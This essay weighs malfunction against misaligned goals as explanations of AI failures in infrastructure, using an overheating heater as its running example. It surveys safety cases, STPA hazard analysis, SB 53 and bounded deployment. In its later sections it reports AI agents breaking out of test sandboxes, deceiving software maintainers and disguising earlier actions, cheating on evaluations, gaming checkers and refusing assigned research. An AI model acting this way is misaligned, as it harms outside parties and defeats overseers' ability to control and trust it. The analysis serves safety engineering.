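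The objection has some merit against loose talk of goals. Any behaviour maximises some quantity if "doing exactly what the controller did" counts as one. Attributing a goal to a controller is informative only if the quantity is simple and correctly predicts what the controller will do in untested conditions. The case for the misalignment framing therefore depends on whether it leads to predictions that the malfunction framing does not, and there are at least four.

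### Errors in one direction

If a controller optimises the wrong quantity, its errors should favour that quantity. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to measure this. They run a model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter. Redundancy, the usual remedy for unreliable parts, reduces only the variance. Suppose the right opening for the heater's fuel valve is 60 per cent. An erratic controller averages 60 with a standard deviation of 15, while a steady one always chooses 75. Both have a mean squared error of 225. Averaging the outputs of nine independent copies cuts the erratic controller's error to 25 but leaves the steady one's at 225. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers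 from OpenAI's o4-mini model to difficult science questions, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias did not change.

A steady error on one heater does not show that its controller has the wrong goal, because a drifted thermometer can cause the same error. Comparing many heaters is more informative. If ten thermometers drift independently and are equally likely to read high or low, the chance that all ten heaters run too hot is 1 in 1,024. Ten controllers scored on throughput in the same way would all run too hot. A shared manufacturing defect in the thermometers could cause the same pattern, so engineers would have to check the thermometers before attributing the error to the score.

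The measurements in *The Hot Mess of AI* mostly favour the malfunction framing. Hägele and colleagues tested several models from 2025 on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. In a separate experiment, they trained models of increasing size to imitate a program that minimises a function step by step. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than how to pursue it reliably over many steps. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

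That conclusion fits a language-model agent working through a long task better than it fits the heater. The tasks Hägele and colleagues studied had well-defined right answers, and they believe none had a meaningfully wrong objective. They warn that when designers specify an objective poorly, the gap between that objective and what they intended could become the main source of error as models become more capable. The heater's objective, r = F, is poorly specified in this way.

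### More skill can mean more damage

Under the malfunction framing, a better model is a safer one, since it makes fewer mistakes. Under the misalignment framing, this holds only up to a point. Suppose that the heater's throughput equals the valve opening u, in per cent, and that wear on the tubes costs u²/120 in the same units. The value to the owner is then

V = u − u²/120

which peaks at u = 60. The AI's score is just u.

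| Highest valve opening the AI finds | AI's score | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 29.2 |
| 60 | 60 | 30.0 |
| 75 | 75 | 28.1 |
| 90 | 90 | 22.5 |

A crude optimiser that never gets past 50 serves the owner almost as well as an ideal controller. Each improvement beyond 60 raises the AI's score but lowers the owner's return.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* describes the same effect in a controller that plans ahead using two models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of which outcomes are good. Improving the model of the world would normally reduce incompetent behaviour. But if the model of good outcomes is systematically wrong, the improvement helps the controller plan more competently towards the wrong outcomes. In the battery example, a more accurate price forecast would help the controller fill the battery more cheaply, but the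 battery would still have no room at noon.

Owners who upgrade to a model that scores better on every benchmark may need a stronger safeguard than before, because the old model's lack of skill limited the damage it could do.

### Behaviour that moves with the safeguard

The error in a drifted thermometer doesn't depend on where engineers set the alarm. If they lower the alarm for tube temperature by ten degrees, a heater with a bad thermometer runs as hot as before, and an accurate alarm sounds sooner. An AI that seeks throughput and has learned that alarms interrupt production would instead run the heater about ten degrees cooler, so the alarm wouldn't sound. It could adjust this way only if it were still learning or its inputs included the new setting.

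Engineers could use this as a test by moving a limit and watching whether the temperature follows. They would need to interpret the result carefully, since companies often buy optimisers to run closer to a limit. A temperature that follows the alarm shows that the alarm setting, rather than any aim of protecting the tubes, determines how hot the heater runs. The setting then has to be safe for years of continuous operation, but engineers who expected only occasional faults may have chosen a temperature that the tubes can withstand for an hour.

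A more capable system could also respond by changing the alarm settings or the record that supervisors read, if it can write to them. This may reduce throughput less than cooling the heater would. The prediction in each case is that the system's behaviour will depend partly on the safeguard, so engineers cannot judge a safeguard from data they collected before installing it.

### Corrections that hide the cause

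When a technician replaces a faulty part, the faults it caused stop, so a drop in alarms is good evidence that the repair worked. A drop in alarms is weaker evidence that engineers have fixed a system with the wrong goal. Suppose the heater has thermometers on only some of its tubes. Engineers notice a high reading and retrain the AI with a score that penalizes such readings. Throughput still earns points, so the AI may learn to direct more heat at the tubes without thermometers, which would stop the alarms while the damage continued in those tubes.

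*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a formal account of when this happens to models that learn from an automatic checker. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train language models.) Let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts, and q the share of those accepted answers that merely fool it. The share of answers that are both accepted and correct is

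c = p(1 − q)

Training normally raises p. But c falls whenever

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

which means that the model is learning to fool the checker faster than it is learning to satisfy it honestly. For example, if acceptance rises from 80 to 90 per cent while the share of fooling answers rises from 5 to 20 per cent, correct answers drop from 76 to 72 per cent of the total. Someone who watched only the acceptance rate would see steady improvement.

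Correcting observed faults can work even when a system has the wrong goal, so this kind of hidden failure is not inevitable. In one of the paper's simulations, runs began with the same acceptance rate and the same share of fooling answers but differed in the answers that the checker rejected. Correctness began to fall early in some runs, while in others acceptance and correctness both rose throughout. Engineers cannot tell from the record of corrections whether the corrections have worked, so they need at least one measurement that played no part in the retraining, such as a physical inspection of the tubes.

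### Deceptive alignment in an ordinary safety case

Safety engineers could cover these concerns in a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain formally introduced the practice for its nuclear industry in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) proposes using safety cases for deceptive alignment.

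They use the standard definitions, in which a hazard is a potential source of harm, a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. They count both deceptive alignment and an AI's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as hazardous events. They present their argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which by 2014 was used in the safety cases for about three-quarters of British military aircraft. The top claim is that the AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Each hazardous event has its own branch below that claim, divided into controls during development, at deployment and after deployment. Every claim in a branch must eventually rest on data or results.

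The heater's engineers would recognise the rest of the procedure. Developers first try to eliminate the hazard. If they can't, they reduce its likelihood or severity, record the remaining risk, and have a named risk owner decide whether to accept it. Feakins and colleagues give the example of scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues a goal of its own. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety-testing company, reported that a training method had cut the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Developers would record the scheming that remained as the residual risk.

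Much of the paper criticises the safety cases that alignment researchers have written since 2024. These researchers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because its developers looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find it. Feakins and colleagues answer that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. They also fault one published example for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument to connect the two.

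The complaint by Feakins and colleagues about thresholds matters most for infrastructure. An influential 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues considers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a misspecified goal becomes a hazard only at that level of damage. A controller that ruined one refinery's heaters would do far less damage than that, but the refinery's engineers would certainly consider it a hazard.

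The proposal organises the problem well but does not solve it, because the diagram shows where evidence about deceptive alignment belongs without establishing that good enough evidence exists. A scheming rate below 1 per cent is a test result, and deceptive alignment casts doubt on every test result. Feakins and colleagues are right that evidence from development would help, because a model cannot change a decision its developers have already made about its training data. But nobody yet knows which of those decisions reliably prevent deception.

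In one respect, the method suits infrastructure better than the frontier models it was written for. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that if a deployment carries even a tiny chance of human extinction, the severity appears to be infinite, and multiplying it by a probability gives no useful answer. They turn instead to the British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable. The damage from a tube fire is finite, so the heater's engineers can compare it with the cost of preventing the fire.

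In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use a method from accident analysis to look for unsafe control actions and missing feedback, whether or not any part has broken. This method suits a system with the wrong goal better than methods that start from a list of component failures.

### Legal duties on developers

Some lawmakers have adopted parts of the misalignment framing, most clearly in California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025. According to the copy of the law in AGORA, a public database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), developers of the largest models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents include loss of control of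 a model that causes death or injury. They also include a model using deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The deception clause can apply even if no one is injured and no component fails.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage the risk that a model they use internally will circumvent oversight. The law's opening findings still use the language of malfunction, listing loss of control among the risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions".

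The relevant European text is the Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", and Apollo Research complains in *All Governances Papers*, an overview of its policy work, that such measures use the term without an actionable, shared understanding of what it means.

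These duties fall on the companies that develop models, not on the utilities, exchanges and refineries that use them. SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which excludes a reinforcement-learning controller built for one plant. The European chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models and "not AI systems", according to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it. Providers must still consider, as far as they can foresee, the software into which others may build their models. According to the law firm BCLP, they must also report within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The operator would probably learn of the disruption before the provider did.

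Operators who want to plan for a wrong goal therefore depend on information that developers have no general duty to give them. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through the example of a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI coding agent to write the robots' software. The hazard is that the agent might be scheming. Their analysis had to account for the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, growth in the AI's capabilities while the safety claim was in force, and faulty code in robots already shipped. They conclude that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could build into their own safety cases, but that developers do not currently provide one. A refinery that wanted a language-model agent to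 run its heaters would have to make its own argument about the model's goals, while knowing much less about the model than its developer does.

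## The case for safeguards that do not depend on the cause

An operator who finds the heater's fuel valve 75 per cent open may have only minutes to act. Working out whether a thermometer has drifted or the AI is maximising throughput could take days. Some engineers therefore leave the cause to a later investigation and design safeguards that limit the damage any command can do, whether it came from a false reading, a badly written score or an attacker.

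### No time for a diagnosis

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Australia's national science agency CSIRO, describes a hypothetical transmission company with an AI assistant that draws on manuals, incident tickets and notes about the grid's layout. An attacker has altered one of these sources, so the assistant recommends a switching operation that looks routine but is unsafe, and an operator under time pressure accepts it. The switching may damage nothing directly, but it can strain neighbouring systems while other software reuses the same false information. Analysts might call this prompt injection, data poisoning or operator deception, and each would be partly right, but none of these labels would help the control room contain the problem.

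Thapa and colleagues suggest judging safeguards by the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to effective containment. That includes the time spent checking the alert, interpreting it, getting approval and confirming that the action worked. Suppose the heater's tubes can withstand 20 minutes of overheating. If the alarm sounds after 5 minutes, operators take 10 to confirm it and decide, and the valve takes 1 to close, 4 minutes remain. A safeguard that had to wait for a diagnosis of the cause would almost certainly act too late.

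Some failures are never diagnosed. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) point out in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that cause and effect in some crises become clear only afterwards, and that other crises make no sense even in hindsight.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

The best-developed method for working this way comes from Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes accidents in which every component did what its designers had specified. In one, the touchdown sensors on the Mars Polar Lander's legs gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers had expected these signals but had not included them in the software requirements, so the software treated them as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

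A less serious example involved rental cars on ferries in Washington state. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The motion of the ferries triggered the devices, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

Traditional methods trace an accident back through a chain of failures and look for places to add barriers or spare parts. Leveson instead treats safety as a problem of control. A system must satisfy certain constraints to stay safe, and an accident happens when nothing enforces one of them. A broken part can cause this, but so can missing feedback, wrong requirements, or parts that work well separately but badly together. Leveson (2020) insists in a later chapter, *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, that safety is not the same as reliability. The heater controller that maximises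 throughput, for example, is reliable but unsafe.

Her method, *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), has four steps. For the heater, they would go roughly as follows:

1. The owner and other stakeholders name the losses they want to prevent, such as injuries, a wrecked heater or lost production. Engineers then identify hazards, the conditions that would lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. Here the hazard is tube metal hotter than the steel can withstand. Turning the hazard round gives a constraint: the metal must stay below that temperature.
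2. Engineers draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives commands to each part of the plant and what feedback comes back.
3. They take each command in the diagram and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. They look for reasons why an unsafe command might occur, or why a safe one might have no effect.

Analysts consider causes only at the fourth step. Leveson and Thomas warn them against listing "brake failure" or "operator is distracted" as hazards, because each is only one possible cause, and analysts who start from it may overlook others. By the same reasoning, neither "thermometer drifts" nor "AI has the wrong goal" belongs in the heater's list of hazards.

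### Four types of unsafe command

Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways in which a command, or the lack of one, can be unsafe. The table applies them to the heater under both explanations of its overheating.

| Type | Unsafe behaviour at the heater | If the thermometer reads low | If the score counts only throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not giving a needed command | The AI never cuts the fuel when the tubes overheat | The reading looks normal | Less fuel would lower the score |
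| Giving a command that creates the hazard | The AI opens the valve to 75 per cent when 60 would be safe | The oil appears too cool | More fuel lets the plant heat more oil |
| Giving a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | The AI cuts the fuel, but ten minutes late | The reading reaches the limit late | Each minute of delay adds to the score |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The AI keeps up for a month a firing rate meant for an hour | The low reading keeps calling for heat | The score keeps rising |

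The second column is the same under both explanations, so engineers can use it to write their requirements without deciding which explanation is correct. For example, they might require that something other than the AI cuts the fuel within a minute of the tubes reaching their limit.

The first row shows that limiting what any command can do is not enough. A cap on the valve can block an excessive command, but it doesn't help when the AI fails to send a necessary one. On a grid, a dispatch agent that does nothing while solar output surges stays within every limit on its commands. The third position therefore needs equipment that acts without the AI, such as the heater's safety trip, as well as limits on the AI.

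Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios the older methods found, plus many more, and cost less. They helped to develop and promote the method, which is a reason for some caution, and a longer list of scenarios does not prove that a plant will have fewer accidents. The examples do show that the older methods miss some kinds of scenario. STPA also needs no failure rate for the AI, because it assumes the worst case and uses no probabilities. Engineers still need the earlier calculations to decide how reliable the heater's trip must be.

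### Intent as one more cause

Safety engineers have traditionally dealt with accidents and security engineers with attacks. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) argue that security analysts should focus less on the attacker and more on the structure that let the attack cause a loss. STPA-Sec, their extension of the hazard analysis method STPA, keeps the first three steps and adds deliberate actions to the possible causes in the fourth.

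An AI with the wrong goal fits neither profession's usual cases, since it may act purposefully although no person meant any harm. STPA-Sec can include it without classifying it as an accident or an attack. Researchers have started to apply the basic method, STPA, to advanced AI. For example, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends starting the analysis early in development but says it can also help with systems already in use.

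### The May 2026 guidance on AI agents

Government agencies have begun to recommend this approach. In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document covers agents built on language models.

The agencies give an example of wrong-goal behaviour in which an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. They also warn that an agent may behave differently under evaluation, misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown, or conceal vulnerabilities it has found. The December 2025 guidance, from largely the same agencies, left such behaviour out, but five months later they treat it as an ordinary risk of deploying agents.

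Their general advice, though, does not depend on whether wrong goals are common. Until evaluation methods and standards mature, they write, organisations "should assume that agentic AI systems may behave unexpectedly" and put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They recommend STPA, STPA-Sec and a related method for investigating incidents, on the grounds that many risks come from interactions between models, people and tools. For example, if several agents together approve a payment that turns out to be wrong, and the logs are fragmented, nobody may be able to tell which agent or design choice caused the error.

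Casper and Mindermann make a similar case for resilience. They devote a separate section of the 2026 edition of their research agenda to society's ability to withstand AI failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

Actions are harder to reverse in a plant than in an office. An administrator can restore a deleted file from a backup, and a grid operator can often close a circuit breaker that an agent opened by mistake. But a steel tube that overheats for a month permanently loses some of its service life. An owner who follows the ranking would have to judge each command by whether its physical effects can be undone, which is a stricter test than whether the command can be canceled.

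The agencies go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Following this advice strictly would keep a language-model agent away from the heater. But the agencies begin by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure, so they presumably expect some owners to ignore the advice.

### Bounded deployment

Thapa and colleagues use the term *bounded deployment* for deliberately limiting an AI system's authority, its connections to other systems and its "consequence radius" (how far the harm from its actions can spread). They want this to be the default for high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions.

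Bounded deployment at the heater could begin with an AI that only reads plant data and recommends valve positions, with no connection to the valve. Later the owner might let it move the valve within a narrow range, with a person approving any larger move and a simple controller ready to take over. Engineers would keep the previous version of the AI so they could restore it quickly. ENEOS Materials followed a similar path from advice to control.

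The study groups misaligned objectives and goal misgeneralisation with *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. These causes have little in common, but each can leave operators formally in charge of a plant they no longer control, and the same bounds help with all of them.

The recommendation is a sensible default, but there is still little direct evidence for it. It draws on a qualitative review of 226 sources. Thapa and colleagues did not test whether bounded plants have fewer accidents, and they list the design of bounded systems among six open research problems.

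### Models as insider risks

Companies already have to protect themselves against people who have legitimate access. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (October 2026), proposes treating AI models the same way. He argues that a model need not be malicious to be an insider risk, because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He begins his practical argument by "setting aside the hard problem of alignment", which makes his proposal a clear example of the third position.

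Nadella wants the controls on what a model can reach and do to sit outside the model. No model should be the only check on its own work, and people should be able to reconstruct what happened without relying on the model's account. An authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that Nadella would apply these requirements to closed and open-weight models alike, whatever assurances their suppliers give.

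As Neely (2026) observes in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, a bank does not give an analyst authority to make payments just because the analyst is brilliant. This comparison between AI models and staff is useful but imperfect. Many employees are restrained by fear of dismissal or prosecution, which has no obvious equivalent for a model. Copies of one model may also all make the same mistake at once, which a group of employees rarely would.

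In March, Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026) had used a different comparison, advising security chiefs to think of an AI system as a very new, very junior person who is eager to help but likely to misread vague instructions. Both comparisons support checking important actions before they take effect, but they justify different additional safeguards. A supervisor's review may be enough for a trainee who misunderstands, whereas tamper-proof records are worth keeping only if someone or something might tamper with them. Even a proposal that sets alignment aside seems to include an assumption about what the model might do.

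### Whether anyone can choose limits without a theory of the cause

The hardest objection to the third position is that someone has to write the limits, and people write limits against the harms they have thought of. Leveson and Thomas accept that someone has to write them, since they require stakeholders to name the losses before any analysis begins.

The heater shows why the choice of limit matters. Suppose, for illustration, that oil enters at 250°C and its temperature rises in proportion to the fuel burned per tonne of oil.

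| Situation | Fuel valve | Oil flow | Oil temperature at outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 60 per cent | Normal | 370°C |
| Thermometer reads 30 degrees low | 75 per cent | Normal | 400°C |
| AI maximises throughput | 75 per cent | 25 per cent above normal | 370°C |

A cap on the valve at 60 per cent would stop both kinds of overheating. But it would not protect the heater if a pump problem halved the oil flow, because the same fuel would then heat the oil to 490°C. An engineer worried about faults would sensibly cap the fuel per tonne of oil instead. That would prevent overheating caused by the drifted thermometer or the pump problem, but not by the AI that maximises throughput, which overheats the tubes while burning the normal amount of fuel per tonne.

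STPA does fairly well here because it starts from the harm rather than from a list of faults. The hazard it identified was hot tube metal, so it leads engineers to measure the metal itself, with thermometers that the AI doesn't use or control. A limit on that temperature works in all three abnormal cases, provided the thermometers cover the tubes that matter.

The objection is stronger at the second step, when engineers draw the control structure. Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe command provably complete, but that claim doesn't cover the list of commands, because engineers check only the arrows they thought to draw. An engineer who expects faults will draw an arrow from the AI to the fuel valve. One who expects a capable system with the wrong goal will also draw arrows to the alarm settings, the maintenance log and the operator who reads the AI's advice, because such a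 system could use any of them to keep the fuel flowing.

The list of losses can also be incomplete. A trading firm might list its own bankruptcy and forget the harm its orders could do to everyone else in the market. Leveson and Thomas would count any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable, but the firm still has to consult those stakeholders or imagine what they would say.

Engineers can avoid having to imagine every harmful action by listing the safe ones instead. For example, they could restrict the AI to combinations of fuel and oil flow at which the heater has run for years with acceptable wear. Nobody then has to predict how the AI might set those two flows wrongly. But the restriction also rules out any better combinations that are still untried, which owners usually hope an optimiser will find. Past experience is also a poor guide to the surprises that concern Sharma and Pursiainen,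 which go beyond anything the designers modelled. In an emergency, the safest action may be one that has never been tried at the plant.

The third position is therefore more convincing about how safeguards operate than about how people design them. A trip on tube temperature works the same way whatever caused the overheating, but its designers had to decide where the danger might come from. Designers should probably draw the control structure twice, once for a component that makes mistakes and once for an optimiser that will use any channel open to it. The second diagram will usually show more channels, and protecting each one costs money. How much an owner should spend on protecting the extra channels depends on how likely such an optimiser is.

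## How likely wrong-goal behaviour is in systems that run infrastructure

An owner deciding how much to spend on guarding an AI's extra channels needs some idea of how often an AI pursues the wrong goal. Supporters of the two framings disagree about this, and evidence from infrastructure is especially scarce. There is no known public record of an AI agent causing an incident on a power grid or in an industrial plant, whether by malfunctioning or by pursuing a goal its operators did not intend. The switching accident that Thapa and colleagues describe is hypothetical.

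The absence of recorded incidents is weaker evidence than it looks, because few AI systems control equipment directly and most of those have run for only a short time. Utilities might also fail to recognise an incident. One expert told Wilden's publication that most utilities cannot reconstruct what an AI system read and did. If so, an investigator could easily attribute an AI's bad advice to the operator who accepted it.

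### Predictors and learned controllers

Trained predictors, such as load forecasters, almost never show wrong-goal behaviour. The main worry is a wrong training target, as with the maintenance model that learns repair dates. Engineers can usually find that error by comparing the predictions with what they later see in the equipment.

Theory predicts trouble most clearly for reinforcement-learning controllers, because training favours whatever raises their score. Yet there seems to be no published case, with measurements, of a learned controller exploiting its score in a simulated grid or chemical process. Designers know about the danger and can write scores that reduce it. One search method listed in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* scores each situation as

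2 − ρ

where ρ is the load on the busiest line divided by that line's limit. The score stays positive until a line carries twice its limit, so the method gains nothing by letting the grid fail early.

The problems grid researchers report are mostly failures of competence. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark that academic researchers designed with power system operators, reports that existing methods struggle with uncertainty, long-term goals and hard physical limits. That supports the malfunction framing for today's controllers, but a controller that struggles to run a simulated grid is weak evidence of how a skilled one would behave if its score were flawed.

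The nearest documented case comes from simulated road traffic. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained a controller to drive a car onto a busy motorway. They wanted short journeys for everyone but scored the controller on the average speed of all the cars. Smaller neural networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car before the junction because merging slowed the traffic behind it.

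Some made-up figures show how standing still can raise the average speed. If the car merges and all ten cars slow to 20 metres a second, the average is 20. If it stands still and the other nine continue at 25, the average is 22.5, but the driver of the stationary car never arrives. As with the heater, the more skilled system produced a worse result for its owner.

Researchers who notice such behaviour while developing a controller probably just correct the score and carry on, so published cases may understate how often it happens. Plant engineers can also correct the score. A flawed score is quite likely in a first draft. It is much less likely after operators have read the controller's recommendations for six months, as they did at ENEOS Materials, if someone also measures what the score leaves out.

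### Language-model agents in tests

Until the summer of 2026, official tests of language models were fairly reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that some models could deliberately underperform when testers prompted them to. It had no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed cases of sabotage. Two of the models often refused the work. Refusals would also be a problem in a control room, but operators would notice them.

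On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which one of its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during a test. In August, the company found a fourth case in transcripts (records of what the models read, wrote and did) that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity. In all four cases, the model's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

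Anthropic's first diagnosis was close to the malfunction framing. It called the incidents "closer to operational failures" because the models had repeatedly described the internet as part of a simulation, and the remedy on that view was to fix the network settings. Anthropic changed its mind in September, after its researchers re-ran Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, from points partway through the transcript. They edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, but the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the original evidence without the task history were much more likely to recognise it as real.

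The company concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it was willing to do harm to finish its task. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. As with the overheated heater, the record of actions alone was not enough to identify the cause, and the researchers learned more by changing one piece of evidence at a time.

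AISI had its own incident in the last week of July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was among 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

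In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived the project's maintainers, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. When someone challenged the code, the agent altered its earlier activity to look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. In AISI's exercise, one agent also left instructions that later agents found and used, so the ten runs were not independent observations. Anthropic had found no concealment or cooperation between agents in its own four incidents.

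AISI's explanation is that the agent was trying to complete the exercise. It behaved as if it earned points for success and lost none for going outside the exercise, much as the heater controller's score did not penalise wear. For safeguards, this counts as a wrong goal, though a much more ordinary one than a drive for survival or power.

Milder rule-breaking is common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried to solve hacking exercises by going outside the exercises' scope or breaking their rules. The rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability, so AISI thinks the details of training matter a good deal. The figures are lower bounds, because the automated monitor that searched the transcripts may have missed some cases.

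Some evidence also comes from everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and getting round data access restrictions. The company considers these cases much less severe than the hacking incidents and found that they had minimal real-world impact.

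### Claude Mythos 5.2 and its low risk rating

Newer models do much better on at least one such test. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, which it had tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios. The figure for Mythos 5 was 39 per cent.

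| Test | Behaviour counted | Mythos 5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking exercise | Action against real outsiders | 21 per cent of runs | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3 per cent |
| Anthropic's simulated replication of an incident | Severely harmful action | About 80 per cent | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1: about 30 per cent |
| Anthropic's weakened sandbox | Use of out-of-bounds credentials or files | 39 per cent of scenarios | Opus 5.5: 3.3 per cent; Mythos 5.2: 3.1 per cent |

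Mythos 5 has three different rates in the table because the tests gave it different opportunities and counted different actions. An engineer could not use any of them as a failure rate in the calculation for a safety trip. The drop from 39 to 3.1 per cent is more useful because both figures count the same behaviour, and it suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour considerably between versions. But Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

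In November, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) tentatively agrees with the November rating but complains that Anthropic's borderline judgements rest more on impressions than on fixed criteria.

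The rating summarises an argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which claims, among other things, that expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Much of the argument concerns catastrophes arising from Anthropic's internal use of its models. A refinery owner cannot use the rating to estimate how many heater tubes will be ruined, because the rating addresses far more severe harm.

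### The sceptics' case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known sceptical argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that organisations don't give a new system important decisions until it has performed reliably in less important work, and that a system that followed instructions too literally would fail at that stage. The gradual introduction of AI control at ENEOS fits this argument.

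Narayanan and Kapoor also treat deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can investigate by testing a model and examining its internal workings. They think the main protection is to make infrastructure and other likely targets harder to damage. Much of this protection would work whatever had gone wrong with the AI.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that AI developers confuse safety with alignment, which is whether a model follows human intentions. A system can do what its developers intended and still hurt people. Engineers assess safety for a defined use in a defined setting, and a general-purpose model has neither until someone deploys it. On this view, a laboratory's rating of a model can't replace a hazard analysis of the plant.

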